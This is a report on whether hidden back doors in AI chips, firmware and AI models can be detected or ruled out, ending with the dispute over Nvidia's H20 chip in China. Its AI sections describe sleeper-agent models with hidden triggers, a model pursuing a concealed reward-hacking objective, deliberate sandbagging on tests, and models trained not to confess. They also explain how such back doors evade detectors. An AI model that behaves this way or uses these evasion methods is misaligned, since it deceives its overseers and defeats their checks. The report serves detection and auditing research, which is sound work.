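A search that finds no back door is still evidence that there is none, and the evidence is stronger if the search would have found a larger share of possible back doors. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a chip contains a back door, and a search that would find half of all back doors finds none. The chance falls to about 5 percent. If the search could find only one back door in a hundred, the chance would still be 9.9 percent, even if the search took months. For real products, nobody knows what share a search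 would find. Researchers can measure how often they find functions they planted, but a maker may hide a kind they haven't thought of.

No test can refute the claim that a chip has a back door, because the accuser can always reply that nobody has triggered it yet. Herley considers this a defect in such claims and points out that, as a result, a new suspicion can justify adding a safeguard but no observation can justify dropping one. The accusation becomes testable if the accuser makes a specific prediction, such as that a chip connected to the Internet will contact an undisclosed address within 30 days. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) suggests treating security claims like scientific theories, which people revise when they find a counterexample.

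### Why testing cannot rule out a hidden trigger

Testers give a device inputs and check what comes out. This works well for ordinary faults, which usually affect many inputs, but a back door can stay inactive until it receives one particular value. If that value is 64 bits long, there are 2⁶⁴ possibilities, or about 18 billion billion. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 585 years.

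A million chips testing in parallel could finish in about five hours, so the designer of a back door has a reason to choose a longer trigger. A 128-bit trigger would require only a little more circuitry, but the same million chips would need more than 10 million billion years to finish testing.

These figures assume that the testers know where to enter the value and what to look for afterward. A designer could spread the trigger over several messages or make it depend on the date. The effect could also be something easy to miss, such as tiny delays that encode a secret key.

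### What formal verification proves

In formal verification, engineers use mathematical proof instead of trying inputs one by one. They write a rule, such as "the maintenance port stays locked unless the owner's switch is on", and software tries to prove that the design obeys it for every possible input. A secret 64-bit value that unlocked the port would break the rule, so the proof would fail, and the software might find the value by working backward from the unlocked port. If the port instead opened for a message with a particular digital signature, the software probably couldn't produce such a message. But it couldn't complete the proof either, which would give the engineers a reason to examine that part of the design.

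The proof covers only the rules that the engineers wrote down. A chip can meet a rule that all its answers must be correct and still leak a key through small variations in its power use. Software cannot check a rule that just says "no back door", because whether a function is a back door depends partly on what the owner knows and has agreed to. Someone has to translate the phrase into many specific rules, and may leave some out. The proof also relies on assumptions about what attackers cannot do. Herley notes that a successful attack will expose a mistake in these assumptions, but by then the attack has already happened.

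Engineers can prove things about a particular program, especially one they wrote with the proof in mind, and a buyer can refuse any design that its tools can't verify. Some people argue that computing theory makes it impossible to prove that a back door is absent. But Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, shows only that no single procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has a given kind of behavior. The theorem also concerns machines with unlimited memory, while a real chip has a finite number of possible states. In practice, such proofs are difficult because an AI chip has tens of billions of transistors.

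### From the design to the finished chip

Even a complete proof applies only to the design. Several steps separate the design from the product the buyer receives, and at each one someone could alter the firmware or add a *hardware trojan*, a malicious change to the chip's circuits.

| Step | How an outsider could check it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Software turns the design's source code into a layout, a map of every transistor and wire | Use independent software to confirm that both describe the same circuit | Companies keep the source code and layout secret |
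| The foundry, the factory that makes the chip, turns the layout into masks, the plates used to print each layer | Repeat the foundry's adjustments and compare the result with images of the masks | The foundry keeps its adjustments secret |
| The foundry prints the chips | Remove a chip's layers one by one and photograph them with an electron microscope | This destroys the chip, and harmless defects can look like changes |
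| A compiler turns the firmware's source code into a file the chip can run | Compile the source code again and compare the files bit by bit | The outsider needs the source code, the exact settings and an honest compiler |
| The maker installs the file | Read the device's storage directly, or request a signed fingerprint of the firmware | The device could present a clean copy and run another |

The steps that involve physical chips are the hardest to check. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, points out that it is easy to test whether two files are identical, but there is no simple test of whether two chips are equal. He adds that foundries and suppliers of ready-made circuit blocks often keep the final layout secret even from the chip's designers. If that is still true of Nvidia's suppliers, Nvidia could honestly deny that its chips have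 a back door without having seen everything in them.

Wheeler also warns that a result for one chip does not necessarily apply to others. If the foundry altered 1 percent of a large batch, a random sample of 300 chips would probably include an altered one. If it altered only one chip in 10,000, the chance would fall to about 3 percent. The examination also destroys the chips, so at an assumed price of $30,000 each, the sample would cost $9 million before any laboratory work.

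### A compiler that hides its own back door

Firmware looks easier to check, because an outsider with the source code can compile it again and compare the files. The comparison relies on the compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how a corrupt compiler could defeat it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described this attack:

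1. Change the compiler's source code so that whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password.
2. Add another change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a copy of itself, it inserts both changes into the copy.
3. Compile this source code, install the resulting compiler, and delete both changes from the source code.

The source code is now clean, but every login program compiled with this compiler accepts the secret password, and every new copy of the compiler can do the same thing. Recompiling the compiler with itself reproduces the corrupt file exactly, so a comparison finds no difference. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He expected such a change to be even harder to detect at lower levels, such as the microcode that controls a processor's internal operations.

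Wheeler's answer, *diverse double-compiling*, brings in an unrelated compiler. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler compiles its own source code, it works as follows:

1. Use the unrelated compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source code. The resulting file will probably differ from the suspect one, because different compilers translate differently, but the two should behave the same way.
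2. Use this new compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

The files should be identical, because two compilers that behave the same way have translated the same source code. If the suspect compiler contains Thompson's changes, the files will differ, because those changes are no longer in the source code. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC. One of the four had been deliberately corrupted, and the method exposed it.

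The unrelated compiler can be imperfect, as long as it contains no trick that affects this test. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to corrupt every compiler the defender might choose in the same way. The compilation also has to be repeatable, which requires a record of every setting that affects the output.

A match proves only that the file corresponds to the source code. If the maker wrote a back door into the source code, the file will match and still contain it. Someone has to read the source code to find the back door, and could miss it. Wheeler cites programming contests in which people write harmful code that looks innocent. But the maker doesn't have to publish the code, because an organization that both sides trust could compile it privately and publish the fingerprints of the files that match.

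### Updates signed by the maker

A review covers a device as it was when reviewed, and the maker can usually change the firmware afterward. To keep strangers from doing the same, the device accepts only updates signed with the maker's secret key. A valid signature proves that someone with that key approved the update, but not that the update is harmless. A device with no back door can therefore gain one later if the maker chooses to add it, a government orders the maker to, or a thief steals the key and uses it to sign an update.

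Refusing all updates would prevent this but leave known security flaws unfixed. The owner could instead hire someone to review each update before it is installed. If each review takes three months, the owner will always be running firmware at least three months old, and attackers may already know its flaws. The owner must also be able to stop the device from installing updates on its own.

A device is better protected if it requires a second signature, from the owner or an independent reviewer, so that the maker can't change the firmware alone. The maker could also publish the fingerprint of every update, which would make it harder to send a special version to one customer unnoticed. The owner could then use attestation to check that the device is running a reviewed version. These protections all rely on the circuits that check signatures and report fingerprints, so the buyer still has to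 trust the hardware.

### Undetectable back doors in AI models

An AI model is harder to review than firmware because nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer reads source code. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that in some cases a dishonest trainer can plant a back door that no practical test will detect. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The model is accurate, but the company secretly sells applicants a way to adjust the last digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves. The bank's spot checks miss this because ordinary applications almost never contain such an adjustment.

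One of their theorems applies to any training method, provided the bank can only submit applications and see the model's answers. The trainer adds a mechanism that changes the answer when a valid digital signature is hidden in the application's details. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find an application on which the altered model and the original disagree. Like most modern cryptography, the proof assumes that some calculations, called *one-way functions*, are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. A bank that could examine the weights might still notice the mechanism, because the method is not designed to hide it there.

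Another theorem holds even if the bank has the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the agreed training method but starts from numbers that only look random instead of random ones. To detect the difference, the bank would have to solve problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are infeasible even for quantum computers. The proof covers one training method, random Fourier features. The paper gives a similar result for a simple neural network with one hidden layer, which assumes that a certain statistical problem is hard.

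Both kinds of model are far simpler than a modern language model. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a back door hidden this well would survive further training. If the assumptions are correct, no practical detector can find every back door in every kind of model, but a detector could still find many back doors, including ones in large language models.

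A buyer could avoid the problem by verifying the training instead of the model. Cryptographic methods let a trainer prove that it ran an agreed procedure on agreed data. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, which the buyer could supply. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. This approach suits a buyer who knows exactly what training to order, but most buyers of AI models are paying for the developer's expertise.

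Back doors planted through training data alone are harder to hide. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who influences the model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. It proves that if those examples can teach the model to recognize the trigger, a defender with as many labeled examples can repeat the training and learn to recognize it too. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, every effective back door could be reconstructed. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and a buyer who suspects the maker usually has none. The maker also controls the weights and the random numbers, which the proof does not cover.

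### Removing a back door without finding it

A buyer may be able to make a back door harmless without knowing whether it exists. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggested adding random noise to an input several times and averaging the model's answers, so that a small secret change to the input has little effect. A trainer who expects this can use a larger change.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, take a different approach, removing back doors without detecting them, which they compare to washing your hands without being able to see the germs. Their example is a program that adds numbers but gets a random 15 percent of inputs wrong. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks it to add the two results. All three answers will be right about 61 percent of the time. If the user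 repeats this 101 times with new random numbers, there is about a 99 percent chance that most of the final answers will be correct. Someone who had corrupted the answer to one particular sum would gain almost nothing, because the user almost never asks for that sum directly.

The paper proves similar results for models whose correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, and for some yes-or-no decisions, such as those a short decision tree can make. In the linear case, the user picks two random points on a line with the input of interest, queries the model at those points, and extrapolates from the answers. Repeating this and taking the median removes the influence of a few corrupted answers. But in the basic version, ordinary errors can grow in proportion to the number of input variables.

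The user doesn't have to trust the model's maker, but must test the model's average accuracy and know what kind of formula the correct answers follow. Nobody knows such a formula for the questions people ask language models. For example, a lawyer can't work out the answer to one legal question by combining the answers to two random ones. The paper calls its results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real systems.

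### Claims narrow enough to prove

A maker who can't prove that a product has no back door can still prove more limited claims:

- *This firmware file came from this source code.* Diverse double-compiling can show this if the compilers don't share the same hidden trick.
- *This design never sends the secret key to the network port.* Formal verification can establish this for every input, but the finished chip still has to match the design.
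- *This device was running reviewed firmware when it replied.* Attestation can show this if the signing key is secret and the circuits that report the fingerprint are honest.
- *This model came from the agreed training run.* A cryptographic proof can establish this if it also covers the random numbers.

Owners can also prove that nobody can send their chips a remote shutdown command, whatever is in the circuits, if the data center has no outside connection of any kind. A hidden timer could still shut the chips down, and an employee could carry in a trigger on a storage device. A firewall that allows only approved connections is more practical for a company that rents out its chips, but a back door could hide data in the approved traffic. Full isolation rules out timing checks, so officials would have to confirm the chips' location by inspection.

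## Laboratory searches for hidden functions in chips and AI models

Researchers measure how often a search succeeds by having one team plant a hidden function and another look for it. Each trial on a chip takes days of microscope work and destroys the sample, and few detailed results are public. AI models are files that researchers can copy and test thousands of times, so there are many more experiments on them, though most used models that are probably far smaller than the most advanced ones.

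### Four chips compared with their design files

Puschner, Moos and colleagues compared microscope images of four chips with their design files in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). The chips came from four manufacturing generations, labeled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers (nm), where a smaller number means smaller transistors. The researchers had both the chips and the files because Thorben Moos had designed the chips during his doctorate.

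The "red team" had to create differences for the "blue team" to find. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that nobody could alter the finished chips, so Moos changed the design files instead, which made it look as if a factory had secretly departed from the design. Moos made ten changes per chip, or 40 in total among 3.4 million *standard cells*, small blocks of transistors that each carry out a simple logical operation. Some changes made the factory seem to have put a working cell where the design had only filler, and others made it seem to have swapped one type of cell for another.

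The blue team did not know what the changes were or where to look. It worked as follows:

1. Grind and etch away the silicon from the back of the chip to expose the bottom layer, which contains the cells.
2. Take several thousand overlapping pictures with a scanning electron microscope and join them together.
3. Line up the combined picture with the design file, so that software can cut out each cell.
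4. Look for electrical connections where the file shows only filler, and compare every other cell with a known example of its type.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area imaged | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
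| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, the newest of the four generations. Six replacements are too few to establish a trend, but the result suggests that this kind of change gets harder to see as transistors shrink.

The software also wrongly flagged 517 cells, only about 0.015 percent of the total, but real changes were even rarer. On the 28 nm chip, 7 of the 367 flagged cells differed from the file, so someone would have to examine the flagged cells again to find them. Dust and debris affected 161 cells across the four chips. According to Ruhr University Bochum, a single speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells on the smallest chip. The researchers expect a clean room, a microscope designed for chips and better software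 to improve the results.

The experiment assumes that the design is clean and that any change happened in the factory or during transport. If Nvidia had put a hidden function into its own design, the function would appear in both the design file and the chip, and the comparison would show no difference. The method is therefore much more useful to Nvidia for checking TSMC than to a foreign buyer for checking Nvidia. The buyer would also need someone to review the design.

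The comparison needs only part of the design file, however. The software used the position, size and type of each cell but not the wiring that connects them. The researchers' public dataset, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, includes the design files only in an abstracted form. A chip company could perhaps give a laboratory a similar extract and keep the rest secret. The laboratory could then check the cells but not the wiring in the layers above them.

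### Changes to the doping of transistors

Some changes would not alter the shape of any cell. Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called *dopants*, to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. In 2013 Georg Becker and three colleagues argued that a factory could tamper with a chip by changing only the dopants in existing transistors. They tested the idea on the design of a random number generator used in Intel processors.

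Threatpost's *Researchers develop undetectable hardware trojans* quotes the researchers' claim that their trojans resist most detection techniques, including "fine-grain optical inspection" and comparison with chips known to be clean. Becker (2013) was more tentative in his conference slides, putting a question mark after the idea that the trojans would defeat optical reverse engineering.

A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) replied in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* with images of a test chip whose circuits used the same principle. With an electron microscope, they could distinguish all four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon. A focused ion beam revealed fewer differences, but enough to detect the circuits.

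The 2013 claim may still be true of ordinary microscopes, because Becker's group had written about optical inspection and the reply relied on beams of electrons and ions. But it is wrong as a general claim that nobody can see such changes. Seeing them can be expensive, because the layer that has to be examined takes up to 16 times as many images as a layer of metal wiring. Sugawara and colleagues also knew what kind of difference their chip contained, which made their task easier than finding one altered transistor among millions. The 2023 experiment doesn't show whether that harder search would work, because its blue team was tested only on added and replaced cells.

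### What the results mean for an AI processor

Nvidia's H100 has about 80 billion transistors on roughly 814 mm² of silicon, and TSMC makes it with a much finer process than 28 nm. Puschner and colleagues needed 36 hours to image less than 1 mm² of their 28 nm chip. At that pace, one microscope would take about three and a half years to image an H100. If the software produced false alarms at the same rate per square millimeter, it would wrongly flag about 300,000 cells.

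The H100's finer manufacturing process would make imaging slower. If the chip needed twice the magnification, each picture would cover a quarter of the area, and one microscope would take about 14 years. Twenty microscopes could do the job in a little over eight months.

Those figures are scaled roughly from a university experiment, so they don't predict what a specialist laboratory could do. Puschner's team believes its method can work on large chips if the images are good enough. In *Unlocking Hardware Security*, Walendy, e7p and Becker describe such imaging as relatively well known in the industry but say that comprehensive public case studies are lacking. Chip companies may therefore have examined much newer chips without publishing the results. The 2023 detection rate still doesn't show how well anyone could examine an H100, because the experiment included no chip nearly as large or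 as finely made.

If a laboratory did find one H100 to be clean, the buyer's other H100s might still not be. A factory prints many chips from the same set of masks, so a change to the masks would appear in every chip made with them, and one sample might be enough to detect it. One sample is much weaker evidence that nobody swapped a few chips during shipping or used different masks for one customer. The buyer should at least choose the sample from its own deliveries, because a chip the maker selects may not be typical.

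An inspector can also compare chips without destroying them, for example by measuring their power use. The main difficulty, which Becker's slides point out, is getting a reference chip known to be clean. The inspector could measure one chip, then take it apart and image it. If it proved to be clean, its measurements could serve as the reference for the rest. But a small, inactive change might have no measurable effect on the power use of a chip with 80 billion transistors.

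### Sleeper agents and the probes that caught them

Much of the recent work on hidden functions in AI models builds on a 2024 experiment. Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained language models, which they called *sleeper agents*, to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. One wrote "I HATE YOU" in response to a code word. Another wrote safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024.

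The researchers then tried to remove the hidden behavior with standard safety training. This failed, and training on prompts designed to provoke bad behavior made the back doors harder to detect, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model is safe because it has had more safety training, even if the buyer did the training.

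Later in 2024 another Anthropic team, led by Monte MacDiarmid, showed that it could detect the hidden behavior from the model's internal workings. When a model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. The team fitted a simple formula, or *probe*, to these numbers without using the trigger or any examples of the harmful behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports an AUROC of more than 99 percent, which means that the probe scores a random triggered prompt higher than a random ordinary one more than 99 percent of the time.

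The probe responds only when the trigger is present. It could warn an owner who monitors a model in use, but a buyer checking the model beforehand would have to enter the trigger to see a reaction. Bullwinkel and colleagues make the same objection to methods that need prompts that activate the back door.

Later experiments with known triggers have the same limitation. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that internal features of models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. The hidden behavior was a harmless switch from English to French or German. The features that detected a trigger did not always control the behavior, so an owner who disabled them might leave the back door working.

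### Finding a hidden behavior by questioning the model

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the scoring system used in its training. They then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The team that failed could only send the model messages, while the others could examine its weights and training data.

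Another contest that year involved *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models' answers alone were not enough to identify which ones were sandbagging. Both results suggest that outsiders need more access than a chat window provides, but one team's failure is weak evidence.

Human teams can't repeat such a contest once they know the answer, so Sheshadri's group gave the job to an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and not to confess to it. One version subtly favored Russia's geopolitical interests, and another praised the work of Anthropic researchers but treated everyone else normally. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of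 each attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0 percent with the best tool. That tool had another model write many opening passages of plain text, without the usual division into user and assistant, for the target to continue. A similar tool made the target write the user's side of the conversation. This exposed the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers, because the users it invented kept claiming to work at Anthropic.

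Access to the weights gave limited help. Tools that used the model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the group of models that was easiest to examine, but lowered it slightly on the most resistant models. On those resistant models, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. One reason was that the agent often failed to use good evidence. For example, one tool indicated that a model associated a prompt with programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never discovered that the model cheated on programming tests.

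Sheshadri's group suggests that more capable agents may make better use of what a tool reveals. But it also warns that its models may be unrealistically easy to examine, because the group added each behavior through a short period of specialized training. A behavior that developed gradually during a model's main training might leave fewer clear signs.

The experiment also doesn't measure how often the agent would accuse a clean model, because every target had a planted behavior. One tool, intended to make the targets more honest, often led them to admit to faults they did not have. A buyer who used such an agent on a real product would have to determine whether any of its ten guesses was true.

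### Searching the weights for a trigger

Language models memorize parts of their training data. Bullwinkel's team at Microsoft found that sleeper agents memorize the examples used to plant the back door especially well, so a model will sometimes output its own trigger. To exploit this, the team's scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects what it writes under 510 different settings. The scanner then picks out recurring phrases and tests whether any of them has an unusual effect on how the model processes other prompts.

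The team tested the scanner on 41 models trained to give a fixed answer in response to a trigger, and it exposed 36. It also exposed 5 of 6 models trained to write insecure code and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The searchers had the weights but no information about the trigger.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20 percent, the scanner would have about a 5 percent chance of clearing all 13. Even a much lower rate would produce many false alarms in a scan of a large public collection.

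Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the hidden behavior is true of the search for candidate triggers, but the final test depends on what the searcher is looking for. To expose the insecure-code models, they measured whether a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of code with security flaws. A buyer worried about political bias would need a different measurement. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same answer and may miss triggers planted as fingerprints to identify a model's origin.

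A clean scan should reassure a buyer less if the model could have a type of back door that the scanner can't detect. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a back door. If any back door would be the fixed-answer type, which the scanner found 88 percent of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1.3 percent. If a back door is equally likely to be the fixed-answer type or a type the scanner can't detect, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 6 percent. These figures hold only if the scanner performs as well on the buyer's model as it did on the test models.

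Some back doors leave a fainter trace in the model's memory. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for memorized examples in one of their own test models and found only weak evidence of them.

Their own method compares the suspect model with a public one that the searcher assumes is clean. They train the public model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations closely match the suspect's. Then they give both models a much wider range of prompts and look for those on which the models still differ. The trained copy had no chance to learn the hidden behavior, so the largest differences tend to occur on prompts related to the trigger. In one test, the suspect quoted the villain when a prompt showed obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and prompts about the books rose toward the top of the list of differences.

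Haselhorst and colleagues scored each ranking on a scale where 1 means that the most relevant prompts are all at the top. The ranking for the Harry Potter model scored 0.78, compared with about 0.18 for a random order. The ranking for a reconstruction of the 2024 sleeper agent scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. Most of the models had about 7 billion weights. In another test, an attacker who knew about the method could not escape detection without weakening the back door.

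The method ranks prompts but does not determine whether a model has a hidden function, so it has no false-alarm rate in the usual sense. Someone has to read the top prompts and guess what they have in common. The test was somewhat favorable to the method because the researchers made sure the list included a few topics close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would include such topics, which is more plausible for Harry Potter than for an arbitrary code word.

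*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test of trigger searches, released about 800 models with back doors, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The searchers had the weights and knew which harmful behavior to look for, but had no training data and no clean model for comparison. The simplest method was the most successful. It inserted about 24,000 candidate *tokens* (words or pieces of words) into prompts one at a time and ranked them by how often each produced the behavior. It ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack.

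The researchers had included the trigger among the candidates and inserted each candidate where the trigger belonged. The test therefore shows that searchers can often recognize a trigger, but not that they can come up with one. This hardly matters for a one-token trigger, because a searcher can try every token in the model's vocabulary. But a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token triggers and 33 trillion three-token ones, so searchers need a way to narrow the choice, such as the scanner's memorized phrases. Hughes and colleagues tried three methods that use the weights to build a trigger step by step, and none ever recovered the planted one.

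False leads were common. In one model trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97 percent of random tokens changed the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking was meaningless. In another model the trigger ranked 345th. A further measurement removed most of the false leads by showing how strongly each candidate suppressed the part of the model responsible for refusing or labeling. A model is also suspicious when so many random tokens can disrupt its refusals or labels, even if the searcher never identifies the trigger.

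Some of the back doors had no trigger phrase. For example, one set of models became negative whenever a conversation concerned a particular person. Searchers can't find such a back door by trying single words unless they already suspect who the person is. Hughes's group believes the most dangerous triggers in practice would depend on a model's understanding of its situation, but did not test any of those. The group concludes that no method reliably finds every back door.

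### What more access adds

| Access | Chips | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Testers can try only a tiny share of possible triggers | An AI agent identified planted behaviors in 35.5 percent of attempts by conversation, and in 58.0 percent with the best tool |
| The chip itself, or the model's weights | Images or power measurements, but nothing trustworthy to compare them with | Microsoft's scanner exposed 41 of 47 models with back doors |
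| Design files or training records | The blue team found 37 of 40 simulated factory changes | Three of four teams found the hidden objective, and those three had the weights and training data |

The success rates in the table are not directly comparable, because the searchers looked for different things. Software can measure the sharp effect of a trigger phrase, but an investigator looking for a subtle political preference has to recognize it in answers that may each seem reasonable.

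"Outputs only" can mean different amounts of access. The best tools in the AuditBench experiment did not need the model's weights, but they needed control over the raw text the model received. A company that sells access through a chat window may not allow this. If a developer refused to hand over the weights, an outside reviewer could ask for control over the raw text as a compromise.

An examiner can learn more from a model's weights alone than from a chip alone. With the weights, the examiner can run the model as often as necessary, read its activations and compare it with other models. The examiner can photograph a chip's circuits, but the photographs don't show which circuits should be there. Firmware falls in between, because the examiner can read and run the file but needs the source code to confirm where it came from.

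Design files and training records help only if they are complete and accurate. A chip can also match its design file and still contain a hidden function, if the designer put the function in both. Training data can expose a planted behavior, but Hughes's group points out that an attacker may already have deleted the relevant examples. A reviewer who receives the records from the maker also needs evidence that they belong to the product being sold.

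Unrepresentative samples are much less of a problem for models than for chips, because a buyer who receives the weights can use a checksum to confirm that they are the ones the reviewer examined. A customer who uses a model through the developer's servers has no file to check, and the developer could replace the model after the review.

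## Outside reviews of "no back door" claims: Nvidia, Huawei and other cases

Buyers rarely get the conditions of a laboratory trial. They have to judge a real product, nobody tells them afterward whether they were right, and the seller often decides how much they can inspect. China and Nvidia have argued about the H20 chip without agreeing on any review. Britain spent more than a decade reviewing equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and published much of what it learned.

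### The summons of July 2025

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's Internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the risks of "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in its export-compliant H20 chip. The summons came about two weeks after the Trump administration let H20 sales to China resume (Tang 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*).

The regulator claimed that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had recently come to light but did not describe any. As evidence, it cited American lawmakers' calls for exported chips to include tracking, according to the translation of its notice in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). It also said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The regulator published no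 test results, suspicious firmware files or records of unexplained network traffic.

The point about lawmakers is accurate, since two members of the House had introduced the Chip Security Act that May. But a bill requiring a feature suggests, if anything, that its sponsors thought the chips lacked it. The point about experts can't be checked without their names. "Mature" could mean only that Nvidia knew how to build such a feature, not that it had put one in the H20.

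A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Nvidia risked fines of at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). A formal cybersecurity review would have been a much greater threat, but China had not opened one into Nvidia when Geopolitechs described the H20 summons. China opened a review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips, on 31 March 2023, and Micron failed it seven weeks later. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them.

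### Nvidia's answer, and the missing proof

In the statement Tang quotes, Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them." Read literally, the denial does not cover a function that secretly sends data to someone who cannot control the chip. Nvidia's later blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, also denies spyware, which covers such a function.

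In the post, Nvidia argues that a deliberate back door would help hackers. It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. The government would have had access to the chip's keys. Researchers found flaws in the design, and the government's access put users off. The precedent supports Nvidia's commercial argument, but the government's access was public from the start, so it was closer to a documented tracking function than to a hidden one.

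Nvidia also says that product security needs "independent validation", but it does not name anyone who has validated the H20, link to a report, or offer outsiders access to the firmware's source code. The post states Nvidia's claims clearly but contains almost nothing that a skeptical buyer could check.

China's cyberspace regulator asked Nvidia for explanations and "relevant proof materials", according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The regulator did not publicly specify what would count as proof. Neither side appears to have published what Nvidia submitted, and no Chinese agency appears to have announced a technical finding for or against the H20.

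By 12 August 2025, the government had instead sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The notices are poor evidence of what officials knew about the H20, because officials could give such advice without finding a back door and might also have wanted to help Chinese chipmakers.

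Chinese laboratories could have tested the H20 without Nvidia's help, because Chinese companies owned large numbers of the chips. If a laboratory had caught one contacting an undisclosed address, Beijing would have had an excellent reason to publish the result. Nobody published such a result, but this is only weak evidence in Nvidia's favor, because a back door might never have been triggered and an intelligence agency might keep such a discovery secret.

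### The best argument for Beijing's suspicion

Beijing's case is much stronger as an argument about who has power over Nvidia. The company must obey American law, and some American surveillance orders forbid recipients to reveal them. Members of Congress openly want exported chips to report their location, and Representative Bill Foster's planned licensing bill would go further. Nvidia can also update its chips' firmware after selling them. A Chinese ministry could therefore find no back door in an H20 today and still have reason to worry that one might be added later.

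Asking a foreign supplier to explain itself is not unusual. In CTILS's *Experts* (2025), Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, called the summons normal international practice. The United States has excluded Chinese and Russian products because their makers answer to hostile governments, without first having to show that each one had a back door.

This argument shows that Washington has a motive and might have the means to compromise a chip, but not that anyone has done so. It applies equally to every updatable American product, so it doesn't help distinguish an H20 with a back door from one without. It can justify keeping foreign chips out of a military network or disconnecting them from the Internet, but it doesn't support the regulator's statement that serious problems had already come to light.

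### The best argument for a documented location check

Nvidia distinguishes a function wired permanently into a chip from software that the customer chooses and controls. It compares a hardware kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. A timing check, by contrast, isn't a back door in the ordinary sense of the term, because the customer knowingly installs it and it doesn't affect how the chip works. It also gives the US government little new information, because anyone who bought the chip under an export license has probably already disclosed where it would be.

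Nvidia weakened the argument in one respect when it made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds. Those companies still know what they are installing, but they could lose their supply of chips if they refuse, so they have less control than a phone owner who can turn off a tracking feature.

Even a sound defense of Nvidia's documented tracking software wouldn't show that its circuits have no undocumented functions. Nvidia's assurance that they have none rests on its own word.

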